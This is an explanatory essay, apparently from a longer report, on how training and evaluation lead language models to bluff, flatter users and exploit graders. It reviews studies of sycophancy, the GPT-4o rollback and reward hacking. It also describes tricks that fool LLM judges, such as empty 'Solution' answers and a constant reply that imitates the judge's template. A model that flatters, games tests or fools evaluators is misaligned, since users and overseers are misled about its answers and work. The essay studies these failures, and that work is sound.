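The expected score of a guess is positive only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The guess with a 20% chance now has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2, so not answering is better. At 75% confidence, guessing and not answering have the same expected score. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would break even at 67%.) The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

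The choice of grading can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that on a longer test of 100 questions, both models can reliably answer 60 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first model answers "I don't know" to those 40, and the second always guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
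| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |

A developer who picks the model with the higher usual score will pick the one that bluffs, because it gives more correct answers and the score doesn't penalize its 32 false ones. Whether quality has fallen therefore depends on how much harm an error does to the user, which is small in a pub quiz and potentially very large in a prescription.

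Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties for wrong answers to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. One extra test can stop a habit such as opening with "Certainly!", because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But admitting ignorance lowers scores on nearly all of them, and a separate test for invented facts would have to outweigh all those losses. Letting the model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing.

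The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that benchmark scoring keeps real models bluffing is less certain. The 2025 paper supports it with proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but doesn't compare models trained under the two kinds of grading. It reprints an OpenAI result that fits the claim, in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. But human raters who liked confident answers could have caused that change as easily as benchmarks could. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, appeared in Nature in May 2026 and notes that confident falsehoods persist even in state-of-the-art models.

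### Careful-looking answers

When a model answers a question about chinchillas with a lecture on ethics, the user can see that something has gone wrong. Such a refusal contains few false statements and does harm mainly by withholding information. The user can usually find that information elsewhere, though someone with an urgent medical question may not have time.

A wrong birthday looks just like a correct one. A reader can't tell from "September 30" whether the model knew the date or made it up, so they have to check it against another source. The harm from a wrong date depends on what the reader does with it.

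Vague and selective answers can be even harder to catch, because a reader who checks every sentence may find no error. Readers may also take a cautious word as a sign of care. The sentence recommending option B as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" was accurate, since B might have had a HEPA filter. An honest assistant could have said the same about B, but it would also have told the shopper that C definitely had one.

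## Why do models flatter their users?

The shopping assistant in Liang and colleagues' experiment told nearly everyone that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted. A model can also adjust a reply to please the particular person asking. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating users beyond what the facts support. For example, a model is being sycophantic if it reviews a poem more warmly when the user adds "I wrote this", because the poem's quality doesn't depend on whether the user wrote it.

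Sycophancy takes at least four forms, and training does not affect them all in the same way.

| Form | What the user writes | Sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "I wrote this poem. What do you think?" | A warmer review than the poem would otherwise get |
| Agreement with a stated view | "I think the capital is Sydney, but I'm not sure." | "Yes, it's Sydney." |
| Giving up a correct answer | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | An apology and a wrong answer |
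| Approval of conduct | "I made him wait out of spite." | "You were right to stand up for yourself." |

Praise and approval are harder to test than a fact anyone can look up, such as the capital of Australia, and harder for a user to see through, because there is no reference answer to check them against.

### What people reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of sycophancy in publicly used assistants. It tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 2. The assistants reviewed arguments, poems and maths solutions more favourably when users said they liked or had written them, and less favourably when users said they disliked them. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by up to 27%. When users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake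 on 98% of questions. The assistants also repeated users' errors. In one example, a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, and the assistant discussed it as Plath's, although it could name Donne when asked who wrote it.

To find out whether human preferences encourage flattery, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons of helpful replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and a regression used the labels to predict which reply people chose. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of people's choices. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage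 points. People's preference for agreement was therefore slight, as were their preferences for length and for favoured words.

A second test used 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of the error above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. The comparison favored the endorsements, because each was the best of 4,096 drafts by a reward model's score, while the corrections weren't selected this way. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's error, so their mistakes show that a good false argument can persuade people, not that people enjoy flattery. Language models may be worse than people at judging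 sycophancy. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting experiment, they chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half for people.

### Some forms rose and others fell

Sharma and colleagues then optimized replies against Claude 2's reward model in two ways. Best-of-n sampling, with up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, reduced both agreement with wrong suggestions and repetition of users' errors. Biased praise and repetition of users' errors both increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The two methods used different prompts and changed the policy in different ways, and the study did not determine which difference made repetition of errors fall under one method and rise under the other.

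Best-of-n sampling selected less sycophantic replies when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation before scoring. The same reward model could therefore detect some of the sycophancy that it normally failed to penalize. In a harder test, the researchers instructed a policy to be sycophantic about misconceptions and sampled 4,096 replies to each one. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's top choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced that to about 25%.

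Best-of-n made replies more truthful overall, so none of this is a clear case of overoptimization. But it raises the question of what determines whether the same kind of reward will reduce or increase agreement.

### A condition for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition from the formula for the best penalized policy. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the starting policy's possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. With r as a reply's reward and λ as the weight of the KL penalty, let A be the average of exp(r/λ) over the agreeing replies and C the same average over the correcting ones. Then

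new odds of agreement = old odds × A/C

Optimization increases sycophancy on that prompt exactly when A is greater than C.

If agreement adds a fixed bonus to a reply's score, the earlier formula for stylistic features applies. With a bonus of half a point and λ = 0.5, a policy that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 40% afterwards.

Agreement can also increase when corrections score higher on average, because exp(r/λ) gives great weight to the very highest scores. Suppose that all corrections score 1, that nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and that the remaining tenth are charming enough to score 3. The average agreeing reply scores only 0.3. If the policy starts by agreeing 20% of the time, the outcome depends on the penalty:

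| Weight of the penalty, λ | A | C | Share of agreeing replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 58% |

Optimization makes the policy slightly more truthful under a strong penalty, but under a weaker one the few charming replies dominate and the policy mostly endorses the error. A developer who tested only mild optimization would miss this reversal, which resembles the rise and fall of gold reward under overoptimization.

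Shapira and colleagues add that amplification nearly vanishes when the starting policy is confident, because it has almost no agreeing replies to promote. This holds only under mild optimization. If a policy agrees 1% of the time and agreement adds half a point of reward, λ = 0.5 raises the rate to just 2.7%. With λ = 0.05, a weight that OpenAI used in its early summarization work, the theoretical optimum would agree 99.6% of the time.

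The reward gap comes from people's choices. If the standard model of comparisons describes those choices correctly, the learned reward favours agreement on average when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correction are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that reply is plainly absurd. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction on average.

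Real reward models encourage sycophancy on some prompts and discourage it on others. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts with wrong suggestions or challenges from users and had a model produce 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This could explain some of the mixed results in the Claude experiments, since the overall effect would depend on the mix of prompts.

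A policy trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across all the prompts than its starting point, even though corrections scored higher on average for most of them. A few agreeable replies with very high scores could explain this, as in the table, but so could other details of the training.

The theory also suggests subtracting just enough reward from replies that agree with false claims to make A equal to C. The required penalty is λ log(A/C), or 0.86 points in the last row of the table. It would keep sycophancy at its starting level and otherwise change the result of training as little as possible. But it needs a program that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's errors too. Shapira and colleagues proved that the correction is the smallest that works, but left testing its practical benefits to later research.

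### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company published no sample conversations, so its description is the main evidence here of what users saw.

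The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and reported no runs that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

A small change in the mix of rewards could have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of λ = 0.05, the odds of flattery under the best policy would be about a seventh of their starting value in the first case and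 about 55 times that value in the second.

User ratings may be especially likely to reward flattery. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone with a false belief is likely to favour the answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's users judge replies to their own messages, whereas crowdworkers often judge replies to other people's. Nobody has tested the conjecture on the GPT-4o data.

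The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Results from offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, were generally good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed this risk internally for some time, but its launch checks did not test for it. OpenAI trusted the user trial over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

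By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on May 2, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block a release.

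The user trial and the offline tests were both proxies for true quality, and the model did well on both, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days. This resembles overoptimization in a deployed product. But OpenAI published no measure of true quality during training, so outsiders cannot tell whether quality rose and then fell or whether the new mix of rewards favoured flattery from the start.

### Before preference training begins

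Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at every stage for which the developers had released a version. These averages of the three models' scores show the share of responses that counted as sycophantic:

| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
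|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct maths or medical answer under repeated rebuttals | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase, from 82% to 94% in one model's agreement with opinions, followed a further stage that rewards checkable answers instead of people's preferences.

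These results weaken the usual explanation but do not refute it. The three developers used DPO or a related method on fixed sets of comparisons, so the study did not cover long optimization against a reward model, where Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts that flattery is amplified most. Existing models also often write the SFT examples. If those models had learned to flatter from preference training, SFT would pass the habit on, as it did with OpenAI's goblins. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should look for sycophancy in both their training examples and their preference data. That seems right whichever stage the sycophancy came from.

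The forms of sycophancy also seem to have different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families. They either put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question or objected after the model answered.

Whether a user's claim changes a model's answer depends on how firmly the model held that answer and how strongly the claim moves it. The gap is the natural logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by that of the suggested answer, and the push is how far the claim reduces this gap. The model switches only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If a model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested answer 10%, the gap is log 8, or 2.1, and a push of 1.5 leaves its answer unchanged. If it starts at 50%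 and 25%, the gap is 0.7 and the same push makes it switch. Counting only changed answers would miss the claim's effect on the first model, even though the claim moved both models equally.

Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. This is expected from training on human text, where professors are more often right. Giving up an answer after a bare "Are you sure?" was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model with further training. When the objection named another option, most of these further-trained models abandoned firm answers about as readily as shaky ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance because a model weighing evidence would keep its firm answers more often.

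The table above seems to contradict them, since its base models gave up correct answers most often. The rebuttals probably explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals became more forceful and included justifications and citations, which resemble the claims that base models already defer to, while the bare objection offered no reason or alternative.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also found that three hypothesized modes of sycophancy were perfectly separable in the models' internal activity from layer 14 onward, although a classifier that read only the replies identified the correct mode just 57.8% of the time. A fix for one mode may therefore do little for another.

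### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) reported two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. The journal version, published in *Science* in March 2026, added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Models can flatter users by approving of their conduct, which researchers call social sycophancy. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you".

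Before the experiments, the researchers measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. Another set described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models gave an explicit verdict on these, they approved 47% of the time. But the typical model gave a verdict on only 1,432 of 6,560 statements, so it explicitly approved of roughly a tenth of them.

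The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is also easy to misread. It can't be an ordinary ratio for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero by design. The 49% matches the average of the paper's three results (48%, 51% and 47%), and the first two appear to be differences in percentage points.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticized it. In the other experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model set up to approve or to disapprove. The table shows how much approval changed ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, with 95% confidence intervals for the main outcomes.

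| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
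| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller in people's own conflicts but still clear. Judging from the confidence intervals, approval in the live chat raised people's belief that they were right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 0.25. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

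All these figures compare approval with disapproval, because the experiments had no neutral group. Part of the difference may therefore come from critical replies that prompted people to apologize. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live chats, only the participant described the conflict, and some participants may have been in the right and justified in feeling more confident. The ratings also recorded people's intentions right after a single conversation, so they cannot show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

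The 11 models were all available by October 2025, and some, such as GPT-4o, were older. Yang and colleagues' 2026 results show that sycophancy remains common in small open models. Neither study shows how much the largest models of 2026 still flatter their users, or whether the launch tests OpenAI promised have worked.

### Can users see past it?

An opening such as "Great question!" is probably just a matter of manners, which people can discount as they would a shop assistant's compliments. In the first imagined-conflict experiment, approval changed people's judgement, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

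The second experiment came closer to testing whether people discount flattery. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Participants who believed they were reading AI advice trusted it less and rated it lower. Yet approval changed their view of the conflict about as much as it changed the others' views, so general wariness of AI did not protect them. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, and many participants described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

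Still, knowing that advice comes from a machine is different from knowing that the machine approves of nearly everyone. The experiments didn't warn participants about this approval, so they don't show whether such a warning would help. Yang and colleagues cite other studies in which sycophantic models misled novices who were solving problems and made people's attitudes more extreme and overconfident, which suggests that the effect extends beyond quarrels.

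The second view is that flattery harms judgement because users like it, and the table supports this. People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologize, and they were more inclined to seek such replies again. A developer who trains on those ratings will reward such replies, and one who tests a new model by asking users which version they prefer may miss the problem, as happened with GPT-4o. Training on user approval can also lead to manipulation, a more serious harm.

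Even a user who discounts flattery perfectly learns less from it than from frank feedback. Suppose half the poems people submit are good. A frank reviewer praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so a poem that wins praise has an 80% chance of being good. A flatterer praises 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, so its praise raises the chance only from 50% to about 51%.

When people asked for advice about a quarrel in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A reader who distrusts the reply's approval still has to work out the other side of the story alone.

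## Which quirks of the evaluator do models learn to exploit?

Flattery earns reward because people like it, and longer answers earn it partly because people find them useful. Some policies earn reward with text that no reader would want. In one training run, a policy stopped solving problems and answered with phrases such as "Solution", because the language model that graded it kept marking them correct. An exploit like this depends on an error in one evaluator, which may be a formula, a reward model or a set of programming tests. A different evaluator that doesn't share the error will usually give the same text a low mark, so these exploits are easier to detect than flattery.

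A researcher who constructs an exploit proves that the evaluator has a weakness, but only a training run can show that a policy will find it.

### Formulas that count words

An early example is from 2017, when Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher trained a summarizer with reinforcement learning on ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with one a person wrote. The scores rose, but readers found the summaries barely readable. Shared words are a rough sign of a good summary, but ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary is grammatical or makes sense.

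Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, ran into a newer version of this when they trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The model may use any emotion word, so the metric has to decide which words count as the same. It reduces each word to its base form, merges synonyms and then groups related emotions using an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions around a few core ones. After removing duplicates, it compares the model's groups with those in the human labels. Precision is the share of the model's groups that are correct, recall is the share of the correct groups that the model named, and

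score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

averaged over five different wheels.

Suppose the labels fall into two groups, happiness and surprise. The answer "happy" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. Adding "joyful" and "cheerful" changes nothing, because the metric treats them as the same word. Guessing at a second group raises the score to 1 if the guess is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The trained model wrote long lists of emotion words.

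In reply, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model named more words (o) than the labels contained (y). They tried three formulas:

| Penalty | Value for 3 labels and 9 predicted words | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log y / log o | 0.50 | 68.05 |
| y / o | 0.33 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (o − y + 1) | 0.14 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the long lists, but the harshest also caused what the paper calls reward degradation. When the label is a single word, the logarithmic penalty gives no reward to any longer answer, because log 1 is zero, even though this penalty looks like the mildest of the three.

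The penalties lower the test score by less than a point, but that score comes from the same metric that ignores synonyms, so it can't show whether the shorter answers were better or worse. Lian and colleagues measured no fall in true quality. The clearest sign of harm comes from a different task, judging whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative, where the final model scored 0.2 to 1.9 points below its predecessor on four test sets. The paper attributes this drop partly to surplus emotion words.

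### One answer format for everything

Learned reward models can miss instructions that a simple program would check. In *RLAR* (March 2026), Feng, Wang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a mix of maths, programming, translation and chat. Of the two maths datasets, GSM8K (school-level word problems) required four hash signs before the final answer, while MATH (competition problems) required the answer in a box.

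With each of three learned reward models, the policy built on Alibaba's Qwen3 ended up boxing every answer. Its GSM8K score fell from 32% to zero, while its MATH score rose from 20% to between 36% and 73%. The zero almost certainly reflects the answer format, because a policy that had lost the ability to do arithmetic would not have improved on harder problems. Boxing everything may not be an exploit in the full sense. It was perhaps just the simplest habit to learn, and the reward models didn't penalize it enough to prevent it.

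The results for the other model, built on Meta's Llama, are harder to interpret. Its GSM8K score fell from 61% to between 1% and 16% after training with the same reward models, but it also got worse at programming, which a misplaced box can't explain. Even when an exact check of the answer supplied the maths reward, the GSM8K score fell to 42%. Some of the damage must therefore have come from the training itself or from the mix of tasks.

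Feng and colleagues also used GPT-5 as an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade responses), with its grades as the reward. They report that the resulting policies wrote answers 30% longer than policies trained partly on rule-based rewards, but the difference calculated from their table is at least 43%. The 30% figure may come from a comparison with the untrained models, since the answers were 33% to 37% longer than theirs. GPT-5 also graded the chat answers in the final evaluation, so the longer answers' higher chat scores are not evidence that people would want the extra text.

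To fix this, the paper proposes having an agent choose or write a reward for each question, such as a program that checks a final answer. The Qwen3 policy trained this way scored 94% on GSM8K and kept the two formats separate.

### Full marks for a blank space

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, was given each question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and only had to judge whether the response matched the reference. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and most of what remained was an opening phrase, such as "Solution", with no solution after it.

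In later tests, this judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 67% of questions from a broad set and 91% of those in GSM8K. A policy whose real attempts are accepted less often than that scores higher by stopping after the opening phrase. A policy can easily find this exploit because many solutions already begin with such phrases, so it only has to stop early. The high-scoring gibberish that researchers found by direct search is much further from what a fluent policy would write.

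Zhao and colleagues then tested twelve judges on five sets of questions, using ten nearly empty responses that included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. The table gives the false positive rate for seven of the judges, meaning the share of wrong outputs that each accepts as right. The accuracy column comes from VerifyBench, a test that uses ordinary responses.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | False positive rate, average | False positive rate, worst case |
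|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM, 7 billion parameters | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary responses barely predicts how well it resists empty ones. Averages can also mislead. Claude 4 accepted only 0.7% of the empty responses to the broad set of questions, but accepted a blank space as the solution to 58% of MATH problems.

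Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Among Qwen models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with few false positives, but the false-positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the largest Qwen model's average rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 13% to 40%. Hiding the question from the judge cut the largest model's rate from 88% to zero on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. A judge that sees the question may solve it and compare its own answer, instead of the response, with the reference, though that is a guess.

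Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM, the most resistant judge in the table, specifically to resist empty responses. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled these fragments wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the ten test strings appeared among the fragments, so the resistance extends at least to empty responses that weren't in its training data. The commercial judges in the test date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

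### Exploits that researchers built

A judge that compares two answers can prefer one that ignores the question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every question. The text imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, so the judge failed to identify the answers it was meant to compare. With GPT-4 as judge, this constant response won 86.5% of comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified real model had won 57.5%. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on the benchmark MT-Bench.

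The 86.5% on AlpacaEval includes a correction for length, similar to the regression that OpenAI's summarization team used. The correction is meant to stop models from raising their scores with long responses, but because the constant response was short, it raised the score from 76.9%.

Responses that praised themselves or told the judge to pick them won less than 1% of comparisons. With Llama 3 judges, the hand-written version of the trick won less than 3%, but an automated search that tuned its opening text raised that to about 95%. These results are a good reason to distrust a leaderboard that anyone can enter. They are weak evidence about what a policy would learn by itself, because the attacks were built deliberately by people who knew roughly what the judge's template looked like.

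The claim that judges lead policies towards impressive-sounding literary nonsense is plausible, partly because fiction has no reference answer to compare with, but the evidence here doesn't establish it. Researchers had to search for the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's story, and a learned model, not readers, found the fall in quality in Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's creative-writing policy.

### Checklists

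Having a judge check each criterion in a rubric can reduce some familiar biases. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) used rubrics that favoured qualities such as clarity and conciseness to label comparisons for DPO. When a chat benchmark corrected for style, the resulting policy's win rate rose by 2.8 points, to 57.0%, while that of a policy trained on a leading reward model's labels fell by 4.8 points.

But the judge can still be wrong about whether a response meets a criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions with either a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses by the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated

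exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

With the weaker judge, the share of newly credited improvements that the panel didn't find rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The rate was high from the start, probably because an error-prone judge makes mistakes whatever the policy does, so the rise is better evidence of exploitation than the level. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards.

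Quality also fell on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained against the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained against the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause:

- In 36%, the response met only part of a criterion, such as giving a drug's dose when the criterion also asked for its side effects.
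- In 35%, the judge credited something that the response had left unsaid.
- In 29%, the judge accepted something related to the requirement but not the same.

The cheap judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Two other papers find the same gap between training score and independent judgement. In the science experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge's score fell from about 68% to 46%, while the score on the training rubrics averaged about 95% late in the run. The paper suggests that generic criteria are part of the cause. If hundreds of rubrics ask for a "well-organized" answer, a policy can earn that credit each time by opening every reply with a bulleted summary. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at every training step only reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. *MetaRubric* (October 2026) found that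 judges gave high marks for a criterion even when the required content was missing, and proposes subtracting that credit from the reward.

In all three papers, the policies found the judges' errors during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead plants known biases in a judge. Planting the biases makes it possible to pinpoint when a policy starts to exploit one, which is very hard in an ordinary run, but it can't show how often judges have such biases in practice.

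A decline late in training doesn't always mean the model is exploiting the evaluator. In *Autorubric* (2026), the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then dropped to 0.698. When a policy loses the reward it is being trained on, the cause is instability or some other problem, not overoptimization.

Developers who can't afford a panel of judges can use another warning sign. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the same policy was to produce them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the cheap judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's own score showed no such warning sign.

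### What a better evaluator changes

Stronger judges made exploits rarer in these experiments, but whether that is enough depends on how strongly the policy is optimized against the judge. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on a reward's accuracy among the best responses rather than its average accuracy. Suppose one response in 1,000 triggers an error that ranks it above every response that doesn't trigger it. An evaluator with this flaw could look nearly perfect on a random sample, but the best of 1,000 draws would be an exploit 63% of the time. If a better evaluator makes the error ten times rarer, the exploit rate drops to about 10%. The rate returns to 63% at 10,000 draws, which adds only about 2.3 nats of optimization by the best-of-n formula.

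Even a perfect judge would be limited by the rubric it applies. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a policy before and after training with their stronger judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but judges asked for an overall verdict without the rubric preferred the original policy on 78.4%. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The improvement on HealthBench doesn't settle the disagreement, because HealthBench also uses rubrics. The judges without a rubric were also language models, which often favour longer answers, but that bias doesn't explain why they preferred the less wordy policy.

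The way the rubrics award points helps explain the result. The scoring formula allowed negative weights, but every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, and most of the gains came from criteria for whether something is present. Suppose a rubric has ten such criteria, weighted equally. Even if the judge makes no errors, a long answer that meets nine of them and adds three false statements scores 0.9, while a short answer that meets six and contains no mistakes scores 0.6.

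Developers can repair such rubrics, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to do so before training begins. But no one writing a rubric can foresee every false sentence that a policy might add. So better evaluation seems to remove the crudest exploits and leave errors that are harder to see. Anyone can dismiss the answer "Solution" at a glance, but finding three false statements in a thorough medical answer takes knowledge of the subject or time to check every claim.

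## Do people notice these failures?

Whether people notice a model's failures depends partly on how obvious they are, and training changes this by removing some errors but not others.

### Which errors survive

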